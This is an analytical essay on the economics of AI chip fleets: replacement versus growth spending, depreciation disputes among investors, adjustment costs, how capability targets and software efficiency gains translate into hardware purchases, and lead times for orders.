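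| Unit | Yearly growth in purchases | Retired equipment as a share of new purchases |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 2.3 times | 8% |
| Number of chips | 1.7 times | 20% |
| Watts | 1.64 times | 23% |
| Dollars originally paid | 1.54 times | 27% |

All four rows describe the same fleet. The developer needs only 8% of its new computing power, and so 8% of its chip spending, to replace what it retires. The old chips account for a larger share of the dollars because they cost more per unit of computing power.

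### What makes replacement more expensive

Epoch AI's prices cover only the accelerator card or module. Zeoli puts the cost of an H100 bought in 2023 at $40,000 including its share of the server, network and storage, which is $10,000 more than the card alone. If the card's price per unit of computing power falls at Epoch AI's rate but the other costs per unit stay the same, replacement after three years costs 48% of the original outlay. The actual figure is probably lower, because the replacement chips would be fewer and need fewer servers.

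Replacement costs more if the developer also needs new buildings. Microsoft's capital spending was $41 billion in the quarter that ended in June 2026 (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Two-thirds went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors, and the rest on data centres and other long-lived assets. A developer that puts new chips into an existing building avoids most of the long-lived spending, but new chips may need new buildings, power and cooling, as Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* If every two dollars of equipment requires one dollar of construction, replacement costs 50% more than the equipment alone.

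Shortages can temporarily reverse the fall in prices. Epoch AI's series ends in 2025, before the memory shortage of 2026 took full effect. The Indian Express' *Meta to put AI chip into production in September* reports rapid rises in the prices of memory and other chips, and says Meta has signed multi-year supply agreements with Samsung and Sandisk. Microsoft has blamed higher component prices for part of its increased spending, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*. A 30% rise in chip prices would raise the cost of replacement after three years from 30% of the original price to 39%, cancelling about eight months of progress.

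New chips also take time to become fully useful. An internal Meta memo said that adopting the latest GPUs "has been a heavy lift, and it has cost us time". MBI Deep Dives' *Meta's Heterogeneous Fleet* reports that Meta's engineers have complained that deploying five or six types of hardware a year makes it hard to move work between machines and leaves some machines underused. If new chips deliver 80% of their expected output, a developer needs 25% more of them.

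The developer must also pay for replacements before it can use them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders in 2026 that the company pays for land, power, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers for them. Replacements for chips that retire in 2029 may therefore require some spending in 2027.

### The cost of expanding quickly

Buying chips faster than suppliers can easily make them raises their price. Epoch AI's *GATE* simulation represents this with an adjustment cost, an extra charge that grows with the speed of expansion:

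I_Q = (Q / (χ a H)) × [(1 + a I_q H / Q)^χ − 1]

Here Q is the existing stock of computing power and H is the computing power that a dollar buys at normal prices. I_q is what the new hardware would cost at those prices, and I_Q is its total cost. The parameter a, in years, reflects how long suppliers need to expand, and χ sets how steeply costs rise.

Writing x for the computing power added per year as a fraction of the existing stock, and dividing I_Q by I_q, gives the multiple of the normal price that buyers pay:

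cost multiple = [(1 + ax)^χ − 1] / (χax)

When x is close to zero, the multiple is close to one. GATE sets a at two years, because a study found that chip factories took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production. It sets χ at 4, compared with 2 for ordinary capital, because Epoch AI judged that the supply chain for AI chips is much harder to expand. Epoch AI did not estimate this value from price data.

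| Computing power added per year, as a share of the stock | Multiple of the normal price |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 |
| 20% | 1.8 |
| 33% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 3.8 |
| 100% | 10 |

GATE's example of these costs is wrong. With a set to one year and χ to 2, it states that an economy investing at a rate of 100% of its stock per year loses about 70% of that investment to adjustment costs, but the equation gives 27%. Epoch AI may have confused the share lost with the share that remains. With the default values, the loss is 63%.

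The default costs also look far too high for recent years. The world's stock of AI computing power grew about 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that pace, the equation gives a price about nine times normal, but chip prices rose far less than that in 2026. The equation also treats replacement as if it were expansion. An economy that replaced 30% of its stock each year without growing would pay 2.3 times the normal price forever, although its suppliers would already have the factories they needed.

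GATE models a whole economy, so the multiple should not be applied to one developer's growth. A single developer can expand quickly by outbidding others or renting existing chips, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. But if every developer expands at once, each pays more for its replacements too.

### Brightman's estimate of replacement spending

Investors disagree about how much AI spending adds capacity and how much only maintains it. In *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?*, Brightman (2026), a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates, argues that most of it goes to replacement. He cites the capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which rose from $175 billion in 2023 to a projected $650 billion in 2026. The companies spread the cost of servers over five or six years in their accounts, but he argues that AI hardware earns most of its return in about three.

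If so, he says, the companies must replace about a third of their equipment every year to maintain capacity. He calculates that only about $215 billion of the $650 billion is a net addition to their capital, or $125 billion if the equipment lasts two years. He told Fortune that most of the spending "isn't growth capex [capital expenditure], it's 'maintenance' capex" (Tully 2026, *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*).

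His figures match straight-line depreciation, which charges an equal part of an asset's cost to each year of its life. Tully gives the four companies' spending in 2024 as $250 billion. Spending in 2025 was probably about $400 billion, since Singh, in *Inside $1.46 trn AI spending spree reshaping the world's biggest tech firms*, reports that it could reach $760 billion in 2026, about 85% more than the year before. With a three-year life, depreciation in 2026 is then

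(250 + 400 + 650) / 3 = $433 billion

which leaves $217 billion. With a two-year life, depreciation is (400 + 650) / 2 = $525 billion, which leaves $125 billion. Zeoli's slightly different spending figures ($230 billion, $380 billion and $670 billion) leave $243 billion with a three-year life.

Half of the $433 billion is a charge on equipment the companies bought in 2026. Brightman assumes a three-year life, so that equipment won't need replacing until 2029. The equipment due for replacement in 2026 is what the companies bought in 2023 for $175 billion. At the rate of improvement Epoch AI estimates, the same computing power would cost about $53 billion in 2026.

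| Way of measuring replacement in 2026 | Amount | Share of $650 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation, with a full year's charge on 2026 purchases | $433 billion | 67% |
| Depreciation, with half a year's charge in the first and last years | $354 billion | 54% |
| Original cost of the equipment retired | $175 billion | 27% |
| Cost in 2026 of the same computing power | $53 billion | 8% |

Depreciation and retirement differ because spending is growing. If spending grows at a continuous rate g and equipment lasts L years, depreciation is a share (1 − e^(−gL))/(gL) of current spending, while the original cost of retired equipment is a share e^(−gL), as in the fixed-life model. With a three-year life and growth from $175 billion to $650 billion in three years, these shares are 56% and 27%. Without growth, both are 100%, so if the companies spent $650 billion every year, annual retirements and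 depreciation would each be $650 billion from 2029 onwards.

Depreciation is the right measure for judging profit, so Brightman can reasonably warn investors that $650 billion of spending adds much less than that to the companies' wealth. For a build rate, the relevant measure is the cost, at current prices, of replacing the computing power that leaves the fleet. On his assumptions, replacement takes 8% of the 2026 budget, or 11% if performance per dollar improves by only 1.35 times a year, and the rest adds computing power.

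Brightman recognises that computing power grows faster than capital. But he uses the term "capital churn" when a data centre with a fixed power supply replaces its chips with more efficient ones, because the owner has mostly substituted new hardware for old. For a developer that wants to train larger models, however, the extra computing power is growth.

Brightman's calculation also appears to apply the three-year life to everything the companies buy, including buildings. Jassy says Amazon's data centres last more than 30 years. If two-thirds of all four companies' spending went on short-lived equipment, as at Microsoft, and the rest lasted 30 years, depreciation in 2026 would be about $305 billion, or 47% of spending. Brightman's claim that replacement takes more than half of spending would then be narrowly wrong, even by his own measure.

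### Whether the three-year life is right

Brightman bases the three-year life on what an H100 earns. He assumes customers rent it 60% of the time and subtracts its running costs, depreciation over five years, and an 8% yearly charge for the capital tied up in it. According to Tully, the H100 makes $36,000 in its second year, a return of 137%, and loses more than $4,400 in its fourth, a return of −34%.

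These figures imply that the H100 cost about $33,000 and that in its fourth year it still earned roughly $3,200 more than it cost to run. The loss comes entirely from depreciation and capital charges. Brightman says the chip stays in service because it covers its operating expenses. His three-year figure is therefore how long a chip earns a good return on its purchase price, not how long it stays in service.

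The fourth-year loss also depends on a low rent. Brightman uses short-term rents, which fell below $1 an hour in early 2026, while the rent on one-year contracts was $2.35 an hour in March. A rent $0.84 an hour higher would have removed the loss. Zeoli assumes $2.35 an hour for the fourth to sixth years, with the chip rented 70% of the time, and estimates that an H100 then earns about $12,000 a year after running costs.

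### Accounting lives

An accounting life is the number of years over which a company spreads the cost of an asset. With straight-line depreciation, $1 billion of servers adds $167 million to annual expenses over six years, or $200 million over five, though the company pays the same cash either way. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) collects the accounting lives that the companies assumed in their latest annual reports.

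| Company | Accounting life of servers | Most recent change Sean reports | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6 years, 5 for some | Cut some from 6 to 5 in January 2025 | $1.0 billion lower in 2025 |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | Raised most to 5.5 in January 2025 | $2.6 billion higher in 2025 |
| Alphabet | About 6 years | None in the latest report | None |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | None in the latest report | None |
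| CoreWeave | 6 years | Raised from 5 in January 2023 | Expenses $20 million lower in 2023 |

Cloud companies depreciated servers over much shorter periods before 2020. Amazon used three years, and Alphabet and Microsoft used four, according to theCUBE Research's *Resetting GPU Depreciation*. Amazon then lengthened the period in 2020, 2022 and 2024, and the last change added about $3.2 billion to its 2024 operating income. Most of these extensions came before the boom in AI spending, so the companies based them largely on ordinary servers.

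On 1 January 2025, Amazon shortened the useful life it assumes for its hardware, while Meta lengthened its assumption. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 attribute the cut to the faster pace of technology development, particularly in AI and machine learning. Among smaller companies that rent out AI chips, Nebius assumes four years, Lambda five and CoreWeave six.

An accounting life is a poor estimate of service life. None of the reports lists GPUs separately, so a single figure covers AI chips and ordinary servers. A company can also change the figure without changing its equipment. When Amazon shortened the accounting life of part of its fleet in 2025, treating that figure as a service life would have implied 20% more replacements a year for that part. Equipment can also stay in use after its book value reaches zero, as Google's eight-year-old TPUs show. For a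 developer that rents its chips, the length of the contract matters more than the owner's accounting life.

Accounting choices can change reported capital spending. In July 2026 Microsoft lengthened the accounting life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25, according to PYMNTS. Some future leases therefore no longer count as capital spending, which lowered Microsoft's forecast for the 2026 calendar year from $190 billion to about $175 billion, CFO Dive reports. An outsider estimating Microsoft's chip purchases from its total capital spending would have wrongly inferred a fall of about 8%.

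### Burry's criticism and the companies' replies

Michael Burry, the investor made famous by *The Big Short*, argues that technology companies overstate their profits by depreciating assets over too many years. He estimates that the largest companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Rajgopal. He has called the practice "one of the most common frauds of the modern era", as Elder reports in *Big tech's $680bn buy-now-book-later problem*.

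Burry's estimate is far smaller than the gap Brightman's figures imply. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft reported $44.5 billion of depreciation in the second quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $178 billion, according to Business Today's *AI boom's hidden bill*. Burry's $176 billion comes to about $59 billion a year, which would raise the annual total to $237 billion, little more than half of the $433 billion behind Brightman's estimate. The companies' figure is low partly because depreciation starts only when equipment enters service, and much of their recent spending has gone into sites that aren't yet running.

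The four companies therefore spend about 3.7 times as much as they record in depreciation. Analysts use this ratio to measure how fast companies are expanding. Across large American companies, the ratio has passed its dot-com peak, according to S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026). Depreciation will catch up if spending stops growing.

The companies reply that old hardware stays useful. Jassy defends a life of five to six years for chips, servers and networking equipment. He says they produce attractive returns a couple of years after entering service, and that customers have already committed to much of the capacity. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. TheCUBE Research agrees that old chips stay useful, but expects faster innovation to push accounting lives towards five years.

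Zeoli thinks six years is about the right depreciation period and the problem is the equal yearly charges. He estimates that an H100 bought in 2023 for $40,000 earns about $101,000 after running costs over six years, half of it in the first two. Straight-line depreciation charges $6,667 every year, which is 21% of what the chip earns in the first year and 56% in the last. Sum-of-years-digits depreciation, which charges more at the start, would charge $11,400 in the first year and $1,900 in the sixth.

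Timing matters because the companies' fleets are young. In Zeoli's model, straight-line depreciation takes 29% of the fleet's earnings after running costs when the fleet grows by 75% a year, and 40% when it doesn't grow. Profit margins would fall by about ten percentage points when growth stopped, even if no chip failed and no company changed the accounting life of its chips. This supports part of Burry's complaint but doesn't imply that the chips wear out early.

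### Depreciation, replacement value and maintenance spending

Rajgopal, an accounting professor, separates three questions that the dispute often mixes up: whether companies depreciate chips too slowly, which is Burry's concern; whether they spend enough to keep up; and whether the investment earns more than it costs to fund. A company can depreciate its chips sensibly and still make a bad investment, or need heavy new spending while its old chips work well.

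He also distinguishes depreciation, which spreads a past cost over time, from replacement value, the present cost of buying the same amount of useful work. An H100 bought for $30,000 in 2023 and depreciated evenly over five years loses $6,000 of book value a year, leaving $12,000 after three years. At Epoch AI's rate of improvement, its replacement value is then about $9,100. The owner doesn't need to spend that money while the chip keeps running.

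Maintenance spending is the amount a company must spend to hold both its sales volume and its competitive position, a definition Rajgopal takes from a 1986 letter by the investor Warren Buffett. Investors often estimate it from depreciation, which works when technology and prices are stable. For AI chips, depreciation can be too high an estimate because falling prices make a constant amount of computing power cheaper to maintain, or much too low because competition can force a company to spend more.

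Buffett's definition justifies Brightman's word "maintenance" better than the need to replace old chips does. Brightman argues that the companies invest heavily to protect their existing businesses, since none can risk falling behind its rivals in AI. If Amazon has to double its computing power to keep its cloud customers, an investor can fairly call all of that spending maintenance, even though most of it adds to the fleet. A developer trying to stay at the frontier is in a similar position, because the computing power it needs to stay there rises every year.

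## Targets that change

The worked examples so far assumed a size and growth rate for the reference fleet. A developer usually starts from a goal, such as training a model of a certain size or keeping up with a rival, and must work out how many accelerators that takes. The number changes every year as software improves, rivals buy chips and customers use more AI.

### From a capability to a fleet

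A training run of C operations that must finish in T seconds needs C/T operations per second. Chips fall short of their peak speed in training because they wait for memory and for each other, so the developer also needs to know its utilisation, u, the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. If each chip has a peak speed of p, the run needs C/(T × u × p) chips. Dividing by f, the share of the fleet assigned to the run, gives the whole fleet:

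K = C / (T × u × p × f)

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, at 40% utilisation. *GATE* puts the H100's speed at about 10^15 operations per second, its rate for 16-bit numbers. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the run needs 6.4 × 10^19 operations per second. That is 64,000 H100s at peak speed, or 161,000 at 40% utilisation.

The rest of the fleet runs experiments and serves customers. If inference takes half the fleet, as it did at OpenAI in 2025, and the largest run takes a third of the other half, f is one sixth.

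| Use | Share of fleet | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 1/6 | 161,000 |
| Experiments | 1/3 | 322,000 |
| Inference | 1/2 | 482,000 |
| Whole fleet | 1 | 965,000 |

The result is close to the reference fleet, but the formula works only while each use's share of the fleet stays the same. If the developer allowed 180 days for the run, the formula would halve the whole fleet to 482,000 chips, although experiments and customers would need as many as before. The actual saving would be about 80,000 chips, half of those on the run. When one use changes, the developer should recalculate the chips for that use and add the others back. For example, training with 8-bit numbers roughly halves the chips needed for the run but doesn't change the number needed for other uses.

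A run of 5 × 10^26 operations is large by current standards. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes training after a model's first stage. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

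With the same run length and utilisation, 10^26 operations would occupy about 32,000 H100s, under 3% of the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Experiments and inference therefore probably account for most of a leading developer's fleet, and a forecast based only on the largest run would badly underestimate the fleet's size. Outsiders rarely know how a developer divides its computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this division as one of three measures that would let the public follow the laboratories' progress.

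A capability also doesn't correspond to a single size of training run, because a model can make up for less training by computing longer on each task. *GATE* expresses the trade as

total capability = training computation × ι^(1/m)

where ι is the multiple by which a model extends its computation on a task, and m is between about 1 and 2. A developer could then train with a tenth of the computation and use 10 to 100 times as much inference on the tasks that need the full capability. In the example, the smaller run would free about 145,000 chips. With a tenfold extension, the trade saves hardware only if those tasks make up less than 3.3% of the inference work, and with a hundredfold extension less than 0.3%. Most single techniques can shift only one or two factors of ten between training and inference, so no amount of inference makes up for a model that is far too small.

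### Four targets and one formula

Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by software efficiency, so the hardware that a target requires grows at the difference between two rates:

h = g − s

If a target requires effective compute to grow at rate g and software efficiency grows at rate s, the hardware fleet must grow at rate h = g − s. The earlier formulas then give a build rate of (δ + h)K under proportional decay, or hK/(1 − e^(−hL)) if every chip lasts L years. When growth is given in yearly multiples, the subtraction becomes a division. If a target demands 12 times the effective compute and software improves sixfold, the developer needs twice the hardware.

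The next table applies this to four targets for the reference fleet. It assumes that software efficiency improves sixfold each year, the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Purchases are shown as the yearly rate when the fleet has one million H100-equivalents and chips last five years on average.

| Target | Yearly change in effective compute | Yearly change in hardware | Purchases, fixed life | Purchases, proportional decay |
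|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed FLOP/s | 6 times | None | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Fixed capability | None | Falls to a sixth | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed share of world compute | 16 times | 2.6 times | 964,000 | 1,156,000 |
| Parity with the largest training runs | 24 times | 4 times | 1,388,000 | 1,586,000 |

All four developers could say they were "sustaining a frontier capability", but their annual purchases range from no hardware to more than their whole fleet.

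A fixed FLOP/s level is the simplest target. All 200,000 purchases are replacements, and software progress doesn't change that number, although it lets the same hardware do more every year.

To keep a fixed share of the world's computing power, a developer must increase its own as fast as the world's total grows. The 2.6 in the table is the factor by which the world's stock grew in the year to mid-2026. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. In its quarterly figures, that computing power rose 72-fold between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, and about 2.7-fold in 2024 alone. At 2.3-fold growth, the pace in the table falls from 964,000 to 846,000.

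One million H100-equivalents was about 3.2% of the world's stock in mid-2026. If the developer stayed at one million while the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, its share would fall to 1.2% after one year and 0.5% after two. World sales roughly confirm the formula's result. A developer with a constant 3.2% share would have bought 3.2% of the 19 million H100-equivalents sold in the year to mid-2026, or about 610,000, and the formula gives 620,000.

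The target of parity with the largest training runs has the least certain growth rate. The fourfold rate in the table is the recent growth of OpenAI's fleet and the growth Epoch AI expected of both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. The largest runs grow that fast only if developers keep giving them the same share of their fleets. If the largest runs double each year, the reference fleet needs 716,000 purchases a year instead of 1.39 million.

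Software drops out of the parity target only if the developer's software improves as fast as its rivals'. If theirs improves sixfold a year and the developer's improves threefold, the developer's hardware must grow eightfold to keep up, and its purchases rise to 2.08 million a year. A constant software lead reduces the fleet that parity requires, but the fleet must still grow as fast. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

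Developers that follow the leaders can copy the leaders' proven efficiency gains. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. Staying six months behind a frontier that quadruples every year takes half the hardware and half the annual purchases needed to keep up with it, but the follower's fleet must still quadruple every year.

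### How fast software improves

Ho and colleagues measured software progress by how much less computation developers need each year to train a model of a given capability. They fitted a statistical model to 1,324 scores, from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, which placed all the AI models on one scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln F + b

where F is the computation used in training, k is how much capability extra computation buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They needed to separate k from b, because developers usually improve their algorithms and enlarge their training runs at the same time. They therefore estimated k within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since Meta trained the models in each family with the same recipe at different sizes. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a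 fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times (7 to 50) |

The result depends heavily on k. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure, which is far above earlier estimates, but kept it because they had no strong reason to remove it. Without that figure, the gain is four- to fivefold. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms for their time instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

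Earlier estimates of software progress were lower than sixfold a year. The studies that *GATE* cites found that the computation needed for a given benchmark result halves every 9 to 16 months, a gain of 1.7 to 2.5 times a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a threefold annual gain from algorithms and a 1.3-fold gain in hardware performance per dollar. Algorithmic and hardware gains multiply, as *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) observed, so these two would cut the cost of training to a fixed capability almost fourfold a year. With a sixfold gain from software and Epoch AI's 1.49-fold gain in performance per dollar, the cost would fall about ninefold.

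Recent disclosures from Anthropic support a high rate of algorithmic progress. Kaplan writes that this progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that some of the models trained with under 10^26 operations advanced the frontier. He also says outsiders have usually overestimated the computation used to train Claude models. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate even without much larger training runs as AI does more of the research on algorithms. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and researchers use it to run the experiments that find better algorithms.

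### Why one rate is not enough

A single s treats every software improvement as if it multiplied the hardware by the same amount in every use. Kaplan's discussion of pretraining loss gives evidence against this. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. It leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and carry out tasks. The figures for four OpenAI models in the next table come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on Kaplan's article. The capability score comes from Anthropic's internal version of an index that Epoch AI builds from benchmark results.

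| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining loss of the four but scored below o1 and o3. A developer that measured software progress by pretraining loss would have missed nearly all the gain from GPT-4o to o3. Some of that gain also increases demand for hardware, because reasoning models such as o1 and o3 write long chains of reasoning before they answer. The developer needs less computation to train a model to a given capability but more to answer each question.

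The gain from better algorithms can also depend on the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, the company records a gain of about 3.3 times. If it had instead tested the 2026 algorithms with 10^25 operations, and the 2025 algorithms had needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the gain would have been 2.5 times.

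Davidson thinks the bias is small in practice because companies probably measure progress every few months, before their runs have grown much. It could be larger for a developer with a fixed capability target, whose training runs shrink each year. Ho and colleagues also warn that the rate of progress may differ between runs of 10^21 and 10^25 operations, but they had too little data to test this.

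Different measures of efficiency also give very different rates. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) compares a 16-month halving of training computation, or 0.75 doublings a year, with a 280-fold fall in cost over two years, or about 4.1 doublings a year. These are yearly gains of 1.7-fold and 17-fold. The fall in cost can include cheaper chips and lower profit margins as well as better software, so using it for s would overstate how far a developer can shrink its hardware.

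The rate also changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The change came at about the time reasoning models appeared. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

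A late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each company sped up only once. Anthropic's acceleration might be the same gain from reinforcement learning, a year later. If so, s has moved to a higher level and there is less reason to expect it to keep rising.

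Software efficiency may also approach a limit. *GATE* makes its growth rate proportional to the distance left to that limit on a logarithmic scale. If software could become at most 10,000 times as efficient as today, a sixfold yearly gain would fall to about 2.4-fold once software had improved 100-fold, which would take about three and a half years. Nobody knows the limit, but a forecast that holds s at sixfold for ten years assumes a 60-million-fold improvement.

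These doubts about the exact rate of software progress matter most when a developer wants its capability to rise at a chosen speed. They don't matter for a fixed FLOP/s level or a fixed share of world compute, because software doesn't affect the hardware those targets require. If the reference fleet's effective compute must grow tenfold a year and every chip lasts five years, the required purchases are as follows.

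| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Yearly growth in hardware | Purchases per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 times | 1,207,000 |
| 6 times | 1.7 times | 554,000 |
| 9 times | 1.1 times | 257,000 |

All three rates are well within the range that Ho and colleagues consider possible, and the build rate varies almost fivefold across them. For this kind of target, uncertainty about software matters much more than uncertainty about how long chips last.

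### When a fixed capability needs no purchases

If software improves sixfold in a year, the reference fleet could then do its present work with 167,000 H100-equivalents. Even if a fifth of its chips were retired in that time, 800,000 would remain. The developer would not need to buy any chips, and could rent out or sell more than 600,000.

The developer doesn't need to buy chips as long as software improves faster than chips retire. At a 20% retirement rate, software must improve by a factor of 1.22 a year, and at GATE's 30% rate, by 1.35. Even the slowest historical estimate, a factor of 1.7, is enough. Purchases are needed only near the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range, where software doesn't improve at all and the developer must replace 200,000 chips a year.

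A developer that only wants to keep an existing model may need even less hardware for training, since it can copy the model without training it again. But inference uses computing power every time a customer sends a request, so a developer with a fixed capability may need more hardware if more people use its model.

Suppose half of the reference fleet does R&D and half serves customers. After a year of sixfold progress, the R&D half needs only 83,000 H100-equivalents. If usage has grown tenfold while software has made inference three times as efficient, inference needs 3.3 times as much hardware, or 1.67 million H100-equivalents. The developer then needs 1.75 million in total and has 800,000 left after retirements, so it must buy 950,000, almost as many as it would need to keep its share of world compute.

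In this example, the developer has to buy chips once inference needs more than about 1.4 times its original hardware. Demand on that scale is plausible, since H100 rental prices rose in 2026 even though the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Better software may add to demand by making each request cheaper.

A government estimating how much hardware a rival needs to train a model as capable as today's best should therefore assume that the amount falls every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise concludes that inspectors would have to track smaller and smaller quantities of computing power to detect the training of a model with a given capability. But a developer that plans to sell the model to a growing number of customers should not expect its hardware purchases to fall.

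### Counting obsolescence twice

Newer chips and larger rival fleets make a developer's old chips less valuable. A calculation can account for this by measuring the fleet in physical units, such as H100-equivalents, and raising the target as the frontier advances. It can instead measure the fleet relative to the frontier, so that each chip counts for less as the frontier advances, and hold the target constant. Both methods give the same build rate, but raising the target while also discounting the chips counts the advance twice.

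Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, gives a formula for the frontier-relative method. The paper studies data centres in orbit, where each replacement has to travel by rocket. If chips fail permanently at rate λ and the frontier's performance per watt improves at rate g_obs, a payload that draws power P delivers, over T years,

E = U × P × (1 − e^(−(λ + g_obs)T)) / (λ + g_obs)

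where U is the share of its power that does useful work. The formula adds the two rates because a chip that fails and a chip that falls behind both reduce the payload's computing power relative to the frontier. If 4% of chips fail each year and performance per watt improves by 40% a year, the payload delivers over four years only 52% of what it would have delivered if its chips had never failed and had always matched the newest design.

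The same addition appears in the build-rate formula, (δ + h)K. With a retirement rate of 0.2 and 2.3-fold growth, the reference fleet needs 1.033 million purchases a year. In physical units, this is 200,000 for replacement and 833,000 for growth. In frontier-relative units, it all offsets the fleet's loss of value, at a rate of 1.033 a year. A forecaster who uses 1.033 as the retirement rate and then adds growth of 0.833 counts growth twice and gets 1.866 million, which is 81% too high.

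Software improvements should not normally count as obsolescence, because better algorithms usually run on old chips as well as new ones and so don't change how the two compare. They do count if they need features that only new chips have, such as the B300's 4-bit arithmetic.

A physical count of retirements should include chips that leave the fleet because better ones have replaced them. If the target covers only frontier hardware, it should also include chips that move out of frontier training after about three years. If a chip would still count toward the fleet had the target stayed the same, its age is not a reason to raise the retirement rate. Some overlap remains between retirement and growth in the target, since developers retire chips from frontier work partly because training runs keep growing. A forecaster who assumes slower growth should therefore also assume that chips stay in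 frontier use longer.

*GATE* measures its hardware stock in physical operations per year and represents better chips by raising the computing power that each new dollar buys. It justifies its 30% retirement rate by both physical failure and obsolescence. Including obsolescence is correct if it means that owners remove old chips, but if it means that old chips lose value because new ones are better, the model counts the improvement twice, once in the computing power per dollar and again in the retirement rate.

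GATE doesn't clearly make this error, since its 30% came from Titan's failures, but its explanation of the figure could lead readers to make it. If the true removal rate were 20% and the other ten percentage points were lost value, the reference fleet would appear to need 300,000 purchases a year to stay the same size instead of 200,000, an overstatement of 50%. With 2.3-fold growth, the overstatement would be 10%.

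### Setting a target and keeping it current

A target needs a date, because "the frontier" in December 2026 is a different amount of computing power from the frontier a year later. It also needs a unit, such as FLOP/s, the computation in one training run, a share of the world's stock, or a level of capability. A developer that states its target in H100-equivalents but cares about serving customers should say so, because its H100-equivalents and its capacity to serve customers can grow at different rates.

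Replacement purchases depend on when the developer bought its current chips and how long they last, while growth purchases depend on the compute target, which can change suddenly. An estimate should list the two separately so that readers can tell which one to revise when new evidence arrives.

A developer has to size each order for the day the chips start work. If its hardware must grow at rate h and delivery takes ℓ years, it orders e^(hℓ) times its current purchases. Turyshev plans spare parts for an orbital data centre around a resupply time of 180 days. On Earth, Amazon's lead time is 6 to 24 months. The next table gives the number of H100-equivalents that the reference fleet must have on order at any time, assuming every chip lasts five years.

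| Yearly growth in hardware | Six-month delivery | Twelve-month delivery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 2.6 times | 618,000 | 1,614,000 |
| 4 times | 1,001,000 | 3,003,000 |

A developer that keeps pace with fourfold annual growth and waits a year for delivery has three times its present fleet on order. Shorter delivery times therefore matter a lot to a fast-growing developer and little to one that only replaces old chips.

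The developer also needs spares for chips that fail while it waits. If 4% of a million chips fail each year, about 19,700 fail in 180 days. If failures are random and independent, as Turyshev assumes, a stock of about 20,050 would be enough in 99% of such periods, because random variation is small relative to the total in so large a fleet. A shared defect like Titan's is the greater danger because the failures would not be independent.

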